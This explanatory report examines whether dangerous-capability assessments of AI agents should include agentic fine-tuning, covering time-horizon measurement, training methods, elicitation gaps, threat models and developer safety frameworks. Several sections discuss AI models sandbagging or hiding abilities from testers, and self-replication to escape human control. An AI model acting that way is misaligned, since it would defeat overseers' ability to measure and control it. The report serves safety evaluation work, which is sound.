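# Whether autonomy and AI research capability assessments should include agentic fine-tuning

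## What these assessments measure and what agentic fine-tuning does

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools. It works through a task in many steps, issuing a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. AI developers, government institutes and independent testers give agents hard tasks to find out whether a model could copy itself to new machines, run long projects without human help or take over part of AI research. When an agent fails such a task, the tester has to decide whether the model lacks an ability the task demands, or has the ability and lacks only the training to use it over dozens of steps with tools. In the second case, anyone able to train the model could get it to succeed.

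Agentic fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on multi-step tasks with tools, either by imitating recorded runs or by rewarding the model's own successful attempts. Most assessments test the model as its developer supplies it, and testers disagree about whether that is enough.

Reading the failed runs helps, but it seldom settles the matter. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, sorted 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, two OpenAI models, according to what went wrong. GPT-4 repeated an action that had already failed in 12 of its runs and gave up too early in 8. The later model, o1, got stuck repeating itself only twice but gave up early 16 times. Looping and quitting look like habits, and training can change habits. But a model may also quit because it has run out of ideas, and then persistence would gain it nothing. (The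 o1 failures also came from harder tasks, so the two sets of numbers do not compare cleanly.)

### Two kinds of assessment

An autonomy assessment tests whether a model can carry out long tasks without human help, including acquiring resources and copying itself. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an example protocol. The protocol covers systems that can complete substantial harmful tasks from start to finish without humans as the bottleneck. METR includes cases where someone steals a model's weights (its trained parameters) and then prompts or fine-tunes it to do harm, so the model need not have harmful aims of its own.

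A task might require the agent to set up a working copy of a model on a rented server. The tester supplies a funded cloud account and a folder of weights. The agent has to choose and rent a machine with enough memory, transfer the weights to it, install the right software and start the copy. An automatic check then sends the copy a question and records a pass if it receives an answer.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) divides self-replication into obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, replicating onto it and persisting there. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 self-replication tasks, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models did best at the early stages, such as getting money and computing power, and struggled with the later ones. All the tasks are simplified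 versions of what a model would face outside the test.

An AI research assessment measures how well a model does the engineering and research that produce better AI models. A typical task is speeding up a training script. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours of active working time to cut the running time of a fine-tuning script, each with help from one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match the results that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. That experiment measured people working with AI, whereas in an AI research assessment such as RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine-learning research tasks, the agent does the same sort of work alone.

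The raw result here is a running time, which has no natural pass mark. Kwa and colleagues counted an agent as passing the RE-Bench tasks they used if it reached the average score of human attempts that lasted seven to nine hours.

In both kinds of assessment, the model runs inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. Kwa and colleagues define an agent as a model plus a scaffold. Any score reflects both, so a better scaffold can raise it while the model stays the same.

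### From runs to a time horizon

The simplest measure is the share of tasks that the agent completes. This depends heavily on how many easy tasks the tester included, so METR's protocol groups tasks into levels by how long they take a skilled person. Tasks in level $L$ take between $4^L$ and $4^{L+1}$ minutes. The tester averages the success rates within each level, adds the averages to get a total $S$, and converts it into hours with $H = 4^S/60$. In one of METR's examples, the success rates from the easiest level to the hardest are 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0 and 0. The total is 3.34, or about 1.7 hours.

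Kwa and colleagues replaced the levels with a fitted curve. Their time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. They model the chance of success as

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\,\beta\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a skilled person needs for the task, $h$ is the agent's time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The tester gets $t$ by timing people, then finds the $h$ and $\beta$ that best fit the agent's record of passes and failures. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is one half. With natural logarithms, a horizon of two hours and a $\beta$ of 0.86, the curve gives 80% success on 24-minute tasks and 23% on eight-hour tasks. That slope is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models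 succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The human times come from skilled contractors who are new to the project and take longer than someone who knows the code.

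The estimates are rough. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and higher for the strongest models, which complete most of the available tasks. That month METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, but only 31 take a person eight hours or longer, and it regards measurements above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a plausible systematic error in the human task times would change a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would hardly change the estimated speed of progress.

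Some doublings of the time horizon also require more improvement in the model than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If fine-tuning doubles a ten-minute horizon, it has therefore probably improved the model less than if it doubles a two-hour one.

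Some of this error cancels when a tester measures the effect of fine-tuning by running the same model on the same tasks before and after training. Both scores are affected by the same unrepresentative tasks and mistaken human completion times, so the difference between them should be more reliable than either score alone.

### Agentic fine-tuning, step by step

Agentic fine-tuning uses trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of one agent run, made up of the task, reasoning, tool calls, tool results and outcome. The trajectory below is an invented example from the server task. The agent has already rented the machine and now has to start the model.

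| Part of the trajectory | Content | Trained on? |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Start the 30 GB model in the weights folder and make it answer requests | No |
| Reasoning and tool call | Check the memory first: list the graphics cards | Yes |
| Tool result | One card with 24 GB | No |
| Reasoning and tool call | The model is too big, so load it at half the numerical precision: start the server | Yes |
| Tool result | Error: a software library is missing | No |
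| Reasoning and tool call | Install the library and start the server again | Yes |
| Tool result | Server running | No |
| Reasoning and tool call | Confirm that it works: send a test question | Yes |
| Tool result | A sensible answer | No |
| Outcome | The automatic check passes | No, but it decides whether the run enters the training set |

In supervised fine-tuning the tester trains the model to reproduce given examples, here successful trajectories. The tester first collects many runs, from a stronger model, from people or from the model itself, and throws out those that failed the check. Training then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make the agent's part of each remaining run more probable. It does so by lowering this loss:

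$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\frac{\sum_t m_t \,\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\sum_t m_t}$$

Here $x_t$ is token $t$ of the trajectory, and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The mask $m_t$ is 1 for tokens in the "yes" rows and 0 for the rest. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.25 to the first token of the command that installs the library. That token adds $-\ln 0.25 \approx 1.39$ to the sum. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the token adds 0.69 instead.

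Masking a tool result excludes it from the training loss but keeps it in the context. If the result shows that the GPU has 24 GB of memory, for example, the model still sees this when it learns to write the next command. Without the mask, training would also teach the model to predict tool results. That isn't the agent's job, and it can encourage the model to invent results instead of waiting for real ones.

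In the example, the agent tried to start the server before checking that it had the right library. Plain imitation teaches the model both the mistake and the recovery. The tester can also mask the faulty command, so that the model learns to recover from the error without learning to make it.

After training, the tester measures the model on held-out tasks, which the model did not train on, because a higher score on the training tasks could come from memorization alone.

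Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, so it needs no recorded solutions. A checker scores each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more probable. Suppose the model tries the server task eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the average reward is 0.25. A common version of the method weights each attempt by its reward minus this average, which gives +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. The update then raises or lowers the probability of the model's own tokens in proportion to these weights. Tool results stay masked because the model did not write them.

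The model must sometimes succeed, however, because if all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and it learns nothing from that task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The model can learn the most from reinforcement learning on the tasks with mixed results. For the tasks the agent always fails, the tester would have to begin with demonstrations, easier versions or partial rewards. These are also the tasks where it is hardest to tell whether the model lacks the ability.

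### Other ways to bring out ability

Fine-tuning is one form of elicitation, which means getting the best performance a model can give. The other forms do not change the model's parameters. A tester can rewrite the prompt, add tools, improve the scaffold, or let the agent use more computation at run time through longer runs or several attempts.

Better scaffolding can improve performance considerably. AISI spent two weeks improving a scaffold for cyberattack tasks by changing the prompt, the command-line tool and the agent's structure. Success on its development tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The best scaffold reached 25% success with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed.

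Sometimes giving an agent a new tool works better than fine-tuning it. METR found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require the agent to use a computer visually, partly because the models' visual abilities are poor. An agent that fails to rent a server because it misreads a sign-up page may well succeed if the tester gives it a text interface to the same service.

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an assessment records and the score the model could reach with more elicitation. When the score is a time horizon, small gains in success rate can make this gap large. The agent in METR's example has a time horizon of 1.7 hours. If fine-tuning raised its success rate from 0.5 to 0.8 on tasks of one to four hours, and from 0.1 to 0.4 on tasks of four to sixteen hours, its horizon would rise to about 3.9 hours.

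### The two claims

One side holds that an assessment without agentic fine-tuning understates the risk. If the threats include someone stealing the weights, or if the model is open-weight (anyone can download its parameters), testers should assume that the person doing harm can train the model. Under METR's protocol, a developer about to publish weights has to allow for fine-tuning by others. METR tried to measure the gap in 2024, and its *Resources* adds that testers with the weights, or with a more flexible fine-tuning service, could probably improve agents significantly further.

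The argument against agentic fine-tuning is that it adds little or misleads. Developers already train their models to act as agents, so a tester with less money, less data and often no access to the weights will gain little by training them further. If the score does rise, the training may have taught the model something new, and the higher score would then no longer describe the model the developer supplied.

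Some evidence supports the first half of that reply. The looping that spoiled many GPT-4 runs had nearly disappeared by o1, without any training by the testers. AISI also found that the best scaffolds' advantage over a minimal one shrank on a standard programming benchmark after late 2024, which is consistent with newer models needing less help. But AISI could not rule out that the benchmark had become too easy, and even if scaffolds do help less now, that does not show that training would add little.

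The answer matters more as models approach the thresholds at which developers have promised stronger precautions. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report for METR in November, found that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Kwa and colleagues found that leading models' time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, and perhaps faster from 2024 on.

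With time horizons doubling every seven months, a model with a twofold elicitation gap is about seven months ahead of its measured score. A gap of that size changes a decision only if the model already scores close to the threshold. If a developer sets the threshold at 40 hours, fine-tuning would have to multiply the horizon of a model that scores 5 hours by eight to reach it, but a model that scores 25 hours would need a factor of only 1.6, which is smaller than the ordinary measurement error.

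## Deciding whose use of the model the assessment must cover

Most people who use a model cannot train it, while a few can train it as much as they can afford. So the tester first has to decide whose use of the model a finding of "not dangerous" should cover.

Write $s(m)$ for the score the model reaches under an elicitation method $m$, which could be a prompt, a scaffold or a training run. Let $A$ be the methods open to the person the tester worries about, $T$ the methods the tester tried, and $\theta$ the threshold. The model stays below the threshold in that person's hands if

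$$\max_{m \in A} s(m) < \theta$$

The tester sees only the best score over the methods in $T$. If $T$ includes every method in $A$, the other person's best score can't be higher than the tester's, so a low result means the other person would score low too. If $A$ includes agentic fine-tuning and $T$ does not, the other person could score high even when the tester's result is low.

### Five kinds of access

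Someone who can only prompt the model cannot change its parameters, but can still write better instructions, connect tools, build a scaffold, pay for many attempts and try jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. For this user, a "not dangerous" finding is sound without agentic fine-tuning, as long as the tester used scaffolds at least as good as the user's and a model that does not refuse. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, point out that jailbreaks keep succeeding across models, so a tester cannot count on refusals to hold. The tester can instead use a helpful-only version, which the developer has trained not to refuse requests. This version does not replace agentic fine-tuning in the cases below, because training a model to comply does not teach it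 to work through dozens of steps with tools.

The assessment's finding no longer applies once access to the model changes. Under OpenAI's policy for assessing severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), enabling fine-tuning or releasing the weights of an existing model can trigger a new assessment.

Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains a private copy of the model that the customer can use without holding the weights. If the service accepts examples of multi-step tool use, leaving out agentic fine-tuning makes the assessment's finding unsound, because customers can do what the tester skipped. Developers screen the uploaded data, but Bowen and colleagues cite several studies in which attackers easily bypassed the screening, and they note that Google let customers tune two Gemini 1.5 models without restrictions on the data.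 Screening probably works even less well for autonomy, because a trajectory in which an agent rents a server, installs a library and starts a model looks like ordinary system administration, whereas instructions for a biological weapon look dangerous. The fairest test uses the service with its screening, data limits and training method, since customers have to work within them too.

A thief who has copied the weights faces none of those limits. Hardware, data and skilled labor still cost money, but a state can pay for all three. Without agentic fine-tuning, the finding is therefore unsound unless the developer can show that theft is unlikely. That was hard to show in 2024. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cited expert opinion that determined states could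 steal the weights of leading models. A developer that believes its security is now good enough can leave out the fine-tuning, but the finding then depends on that security, and whoever writes up the assessment should state that.

A model could also steal its own weights through self-replication. If it copied them to an outside server, it could in principle arrange its own further training there. But it would have to make the first copy with the abilities it already had, so the model as supplied is the right one to test for escape without human help.

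Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, as a thief could with stolen weights, so the developer cannot argue that security will prevent it. Leaving agentic fine-tuning out of the assessment is most harmful for these models. The developer cannot recall or patch the weights if someone later trains them into a capable autonomous agent, and training methods published after the release will work on them too. Even an assessment that includes fine-tuning covers only the methods known at the time. OpenAI applied malicious fine-tuning to its gpt-oss models before publishing their weights.

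The developer's own staff can do anything a thief can, with better data and more computing power, and they can start before anyone outside sees the model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that development and internal use already carry risk, and recommends earlier testing and better forecasting. Internal use matters most for AI research, since the company's researchers are the people the model would speed up or replace. If they use the same model as customers, testing that model is enough for now. If one team has tuned a version on the company's own code and experiment records, testing the general model gives little evidence about the version doing the research. The tester then needs access to the tuned version but doesn't need to do a new training run.

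A malicious insider who secretly trains a copy of the model is in effect a thief. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists insiders modifying models without authorization among the dangers a developer should account for once AI can automate research.

### What people could bring out and what deployment could

A model might also do something dangerous that nobody intended. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* separates the two problems. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what a human adversary could achieve by modifying the model or interacting with it. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on how dangerously the model might perform because something in deployment unlocks behavior that the test did not. Both can use prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning. The first uses a red team, people who attack the system on the developer's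 behalf, as a substitute for the human adversary. The second uses a deliberately pessimistic version of the model as a substitute for the model the developer does not trust.

Judging a red team means comparing its labor and skill with those of the people it stands in for. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber the lone terrorists they stand in for and are better at the work. No red team can stand in for everyone who works on open-weight models. A red team can keep up with lone attackers by adopting each published technique and repeating the tests, but an alarming result from a repeat test helps only if the developer still controls the weights and can respond.

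When the concern is what the model itself might do, fine-tuning serves a different purpose, which is to remove underperformance. A model may sandbag (score low on purpose), be averse to harmful tasks even in its helpful-only version, or imitate how a person would do a task when it has a better method. Training on similar tasks penalizes low scores, so it should remove these behaviors, provided they also occur during training. Redwood Research gives the example of ten dangerous tasks split at random into five for training and five for testing. If collusion appears only among the test tasks, and the model underperforms only on collusion, training won't correct the underperformance.

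Redwood Research concludes that prompting a helpful-only version will probably be enough if a developer can show that sandbagging is unlikely. It judged the models of the time incapable of sandbagging in such a targeted way, but that judgment is less reliable now. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still argued that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. But it listed among the limitations of its case that those capabilities might be stronger, and that models might recognize evaluations more often, than it believes.

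For self-replication, the human adversary is someone who holds the weights and wants an agent that spreads. Training the model on server tasks is an obvious thing to try, so human-bounding elicitation has to include it. If a deployed model instead starts copying itself unprompted, nobody has trained it on server tasks first, and the tester needs fine-tuning only to check that the model was not holding back. A small training set should be enough for that check, since Redwood Research expects that removing sandbagging, like removing refusals, would take few examples. A tester who trains on thousands of trajectories is measuring what a person could train the model to do.

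For automated AI research, the human adversary is more likely to be a rival company or a state with stolen weights. It has its own machine-learning engineers, and a small testing team cannot claim to outmatch them. Hidden ability is less of a worry here, because developers constantly try to make their models better at research. Redwood Research observes that a model that sandbagged on research in general would have to keep doing so despite all of that effort. Developers make no comparable effort to improve self-replication, although they train many of its component skills, such as running servers. A low score on self-replication therefore gives somewhat more reason to suspect sandbagging than a low score on AI research does.

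The training method matters too. On RE-Bench, agents call the scoring function about eight times as often as people do, so training agents to imitate human runs could make them worse. A poor score after that kind of training is therefore weak evidence that the model couldn't do better with a different method.

### The case for inclusion, premise by premise

The argument for including agentic fine-tuning needs five premises:

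1. Someone whose use the assessment must cover can train the model.
2. That person would find it worthwhile to train the model for autonomous work or AI research.
3. The training would raise performance beyond what prompts, tools and scaffolds achieve.
4. The rise could take the model over the threshold.
5. The tester can train the model about as well as that person could.

If the first four hold, a dangerous model can pass an assessment that leaves out agentic fine-tuning. The fifth determines whether adding the fine-tuning would fix this.

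The kind of access people have to a model determines who can train it, but whether they have a motive to do so is easier to overlook. Barnett and Thiergart point out that while AI systems do not greatly exceed human abilities, a sophisticated attacker may find it easier to do a job directly than to draw the ability out of a model. That changes once the model offers something new or makes dangerous work cheap to automate at scale. By this reasoning, there is less motive to train a model for self-replication than for AI research. A criminal who wants software that spreads can already write a computer worm, and would need a reason to prefer an agent that requires expensive hardware for every copy. The motive is clear for AI research, because whoever holds the weights may be a competitor who would otherwise have to hire researchers.

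The third premise, that training adds something prompts and scaffolds cannot, is the most disputed. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a LessWrong post by a former OpenAI employee, largely assumes it. The post argues that companies underestimate risk because they don't test task-specific versions, which they could train to show how capable a model can become at one dangerous task. Its example is designing novel bioweapons, not autonomy. When the post appeared, only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions, and the author found limited public evidence that it was doing so.

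One commenter, whose team helped start dangerous-capability testing in 2022, recalled warning then that the tests would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of them. Colleagues agreed that it would, but almost three years later fine-tuning was still not the norm. The warning goes too far, because although low scores without fine-tuning are misleading, a high score still shows that the danger is real.

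Another commenter objected that the most capable version of a model does not exist yet when the developer releases it, since people keep building better scaffolds. The author largely agreed, but replied that companies sometimes have specialized versions in-house and do not seem to test those either. This narrower criticism is much harder to reject, because a company can test the best version it has already built. It has the weights and has already paid for the training, so the usual objections about access and cost do not apply.

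Whether the rise could cross the threshold depends on how the developer defines it. OpenAI's "High" level for AI self-improvement is an effect equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. That effect is fairly close to what an AI research assessment measures, so a modest gain from training could matter. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is harder to reach by tuning one model. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, with automated research plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

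That second route does not depend on any one model's score. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November filing in which Anthropic declared the threshold met because of the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, saying it did not think the model met the threshold but was uncertain. Fine-tuning Mythos 5.2 might have reduced that uncertainty, but Anthropic's determination did not depend on that model's result.

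If a tester trains the model badly and the score doesn't change, the result is only weak evidence that better training wouldn't raise it. The tester's lack of skill doesn't justify skipping the training, however. If the first four premises hold and the tester cannot train well, the assessment's finding is still unsound, by an unknown amount.

### Why a low score is never an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart make the more general claim that no evaluation can establish an upper bound on what a model can do. Passing a test proves that a model has an ability, but failing is only weak evidence that it lacks one, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything the model can do. More training, a new scaffold or a new way of interacting with the model might turn the failure into a success. In one test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo exploited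 5% of the flaws of one type. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% in several attempts. This improvement came from a scaffold and not from training, but it shows how badly a test can understate a model's abilities. A model can also learn during the task itself, so one that narrowly fails each component of a dangerous task might still manage the whole.

In the notation above, the claim is about the maximum of $s(m)$ over every possible method, including those nobody has invented. Agentic fine-tuning adds one more family of methods to $T$ and leaves that maximum as unknown as before. It can still help in assessing misuse, where the tester needs to know only the most that the relevant people could reach. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could establish this limit in principle if they are better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities,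 and they name access to fine-tuning as one advantage testers could have. The advantage disappears if the weights leak. They also thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of the time missed important threats or failed to bring out what models could do.

Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound. This is compatible with the earlier position, despite seeming to contradict it, because Redwood's bound applies to particular models in a particular deployment and holds only if its assumptions about the adversary are correct. A tester can defend such a bound, but quoting the number without the assumptions is misleading.

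Autonomous risk is harder to assess, since a misaligned model might use abilities that no human tester has discovered. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that fine-tuning can reveal such abilities, because testers cannot train on examples they do not have. This objection applies fully to supervised fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning needs no recorded solutions, so it could reward a strategy that no person had thought of, provided the model tries it at least once. A model could prevent this by deliberately avoiding promising strategies during training, although Redwood Research suggests that overseers could often counter this by telling the model which strategies to try.

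### What the written rules require

Four sets of rules bear on how thoroughly a large developer elicits a model's capabilities before declaring the model safe. Three are the companies' own frameworks, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The fourth is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI also wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the EU Code and a Californian law.

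| Document | What the developer should do | Fine-tuning | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Approximate what the adversary could extract: strongest settings, almost no refusals, best available scaffolds | Named as an example, for when OpenAI will release the weights | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Treat any one-time result as a lower bound and add safety margins | Not named in the passage on elicitation | Cyber, weapons, manipulation, loss of control |
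| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | Put significant effort into investigating the case for risk and publish the evidence | No elicitation method prescribed for risk reports | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 version | Give the model scaffolding and other augmentations, to reflect the systems people are likely to build with it | Possible under "augmentations", not required | Includes machine-learning research |
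| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Minimize under-elicitation and match what realistic misusers could do | Named among the example techniques | All systemic risks, including loss of control |

OpenAI ties fine-tuning to the release of weights, so its assessments may not cover what a thief could do by fine-tuning a stolen model. It tailors elicitation to the access it expects people to have, and a company does not expect theft. The framework requires stronger security for the weights when a model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement. But a model could score below "High" because nobody fine-tuned it, and so never trigger the security that would justify ignoring thieves. In the 2023 beta version, OpenAI wrote more broadly that fine-tuning and other domain-specific enhancements may better elicit a model's capabilities, without mentioning the release of weights.

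OpenAI puts self-replication in a research category rather than among the risks it tracks most closely. It develops threat models and tests for risks in this category but has set no thresholds. The other OpenAI document comes closer to a threshold, since the highest of its three tiers for loss of control includes a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity against active countermeasures. However, OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement.

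These rules may soon change. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework. However, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework to a new model on September 1. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Under that proposal, assessments would cover models that so far only the developer's staff can use.

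Anthropic recommends that the industry make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not cause catastrophic harm with "stolen or modified model weights", which is the threat that fine-tuning would test. But Anthropic also writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Readers of its risk reports therefore have to check whether the company tested modified models or only argued that nobody could get hold of the weights. The company's record gives some reason to check. In 2024 it admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out its earlier threshold for AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments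 than it would like.

The EU Code covers both of Redwood's concerns. Its signatories commit to matching the elicitation that realistic misusers could manage and to minimizing the risk that a model deceives its testers, for instance by sandbagging. Fine-tuning is one of several techniques the Code offers for this, so a developer whose users can only prompt the model could reasonably leave it out. But a developer about to publish a model's weights would struggle to argue that it had matched realistic misusers if it had done no fine-tuning.

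## Estimating how much ability is missed without fine-tuning

In results published since 2024, the gains from training models as agents range from almost nothing to about 50 percentage points. The size of the gain depends largely on how much agent training the model already had and how closely the new training resembles the test.

### METR's experiment of March 2024

METR's protocol calls for a safety margin to cover abilities that later work on a model could unlock. The developer might do that work before the next assessment, or a thief might do it with stolen weights. In March 2024, METR published an experiment on how large the margin should be, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Those models are far behind today's, so the scores are out of date, but the experiment is still useful because it measured the effect of the developer's own training separately from the effect of the work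 a tester adds afterwards.

The test set contained 195 tasks in 12 families. Agents repaired broken servers, for example, or kept a process running while a hostile program tried to shut it down. The only machine-learning task was a simple one, retraining an image classifier on pictures of food. Question answering and reasoning made up about 61% of the weighting, which METR considered too much. Each run had a budget of 500,000 tokens, meant to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needs, and success rates had levelled off by that point.

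METR first compared versions of GPT-4 in the same basic scaffold, which could only run Bash and Python commands. The raw pretrained version succeeded on 5±2% of the tasks, even with an example of agent behavior in its prompt. The June 2023 release, which had been through OpenAI's post-training (the training that turns a raw model into a usable product), succeeded on 30±6%. That gain is about as large as the one from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

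Then METR kept the June release and improved the agent around it. It rewrote the prompts and added tools for browsing, editing files, structured reasoning and reading images. In the most elaborate version, the agent proposed eight actions at every step, and a reward model chose among them. METR had made the reward model by fine-tuning another copy of GPT-4 on 8,947 human ratings of actions. Together, these changes raised the score by eight points to 38±6%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

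The error bars are 95% intervals. If they are independent, the true gain could be anything from zero to about 16 points, so the result does not show that the gain was small. METR also trained only the model that judged the actions, not the one that proposed them. The eight points therefore measure the effect of better scaffolding with a trained judge, and METR did no agentic fine-tuning of its own in this experiment.

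METR concluded that testers should make sure a model has been trained in following instructions and in basic agency before they evaluate it. It also tentatively concluded that once a developer has competently trained a model as an agent, dramatically raising its abilities does not seem easy, though it expected that substantial room for improvement remained.

METR also warned that its figures could be too high because it chose tasks that it expected to separate these agents. For some task families, it first ran an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo and kept the family only if that agent succeeded at something, which exaggerates differences between agents of roughly that strength. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so that model's 5% is probably lower than it could have been.

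The reasons the figures could be too low matter more for dangerous-capability tests. The tasks were not especially dangerous, and dangerous skills may be further from what OpenAI had already trained for, leaving more room for easy gains. METR could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which offered only supervised fine-tuning and probably adjusted a small number of parameters. METR's choice of techniques was also idiosyncratic, and it did not try the obvious step of fine-tuning the acting model on human demonstrations. Finally, METR designed its improvements for GPT-4 and reused them on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the older model may have scored too low. That would make the gap between the two generations look too wide, and the gains from elicitation look too small by comparison.

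### Models with little agent training

The large first jump also appears in open-weight models. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min et al., 2025) trained three small models on recorded web-navigation runs and tested them on WebArena-Lite, a set of website tasks. The success rate rose from 2.4% to 22.4% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and from 5.5% to 17.0% for GLM-4-9B, but only by 4.3 points, from 3.0% to 7.3%, for Qwen2.5-7B. A tester who fine-tuned only Qwen might have concluded that the training makes little difference.

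Hahm and colleagues also fine-tuned two commercial models whose weights are not public on recorded runs in which the agent acts by writing code. On a set of simulated household tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini improved from 41.1% to 70.2% and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 50.8% to 83.9%. Someone without access to the weights can therefore get large gains from fine-tuning, at least on narrow tasks.

Most of the other results come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems from open-source projects. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a coding model from 2024, resolves 9.0% of them without further training, according to *SWE-TRACE* (2026). After supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the same model reached 61.4% in *SWE-Master* (2026). Training does not account for the whole 52-point difference, because the two teams used different scaffolds and SWE-Master includes its own scaffold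 design. But supervised fine-tuning alone can produce strong agents. *SWE-Lego* (2026) used 18,000 validated expert trajectories to bring Qwen3-8B to 42.2% and Qwen3-32B to 52.6%.

Other kinds of elicitation can still improve a model's performance after training. The larger model in *SWE-TRACE* scored 63.5% after training, and a guided search at run time raised that to 71.2%. A tester who fine-tunes a model and then runs it once in a plain scaffold can therefore still underestimate its ability by a sizable margin.

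Memorization may inflate absolute scores on SWE-bench Verified. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark after finding that leading models could reproduce the reference fixes from memory. This affects a comparison of scores before and after fine-tuning less, since the model has memorized the same fixes both times, though fine-tuning could make it better at recalling them.

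### Models already trained as agents

For current models, the more relevant results come from further training a model that its developer has already trained for agent work. The largest case is Composer 2, which the AI code editor company Cursor built from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. Cursor continued Kimi's pretraining on code, then applied large-scale reinforcement learning in the same scaffold that its customers use.

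After further training, Kimi's score rose from 47.3% to 61.7% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and from 65.1% to 73.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers more programming languages than the original SWE-bench. But the starting scores come from running Kimi in Cursor's scaffold. Moonshot reports higher starting scores for Kimi, 73.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual and 50.8% on Terminal-Bench, which reduce the gains to less than one point and about 11 points. Part of the apparent gain from training may therefore come from the model adapting to the trainer's scaffold. A tester should run the untrained model in the best scaffold available for it before attributing the difference to training.

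Cursor's biggest improvement was on CursorBench, a benchmark it built from its own engineers' coding sessions, where the score rose from 36.0% to 61.3%. The tasks have shorter descriptions than those in public benchmarks and need far larger changes, with a median of 181 lines compared with 7 to 10. They are also much closer to the work Cursor trained the model to do.

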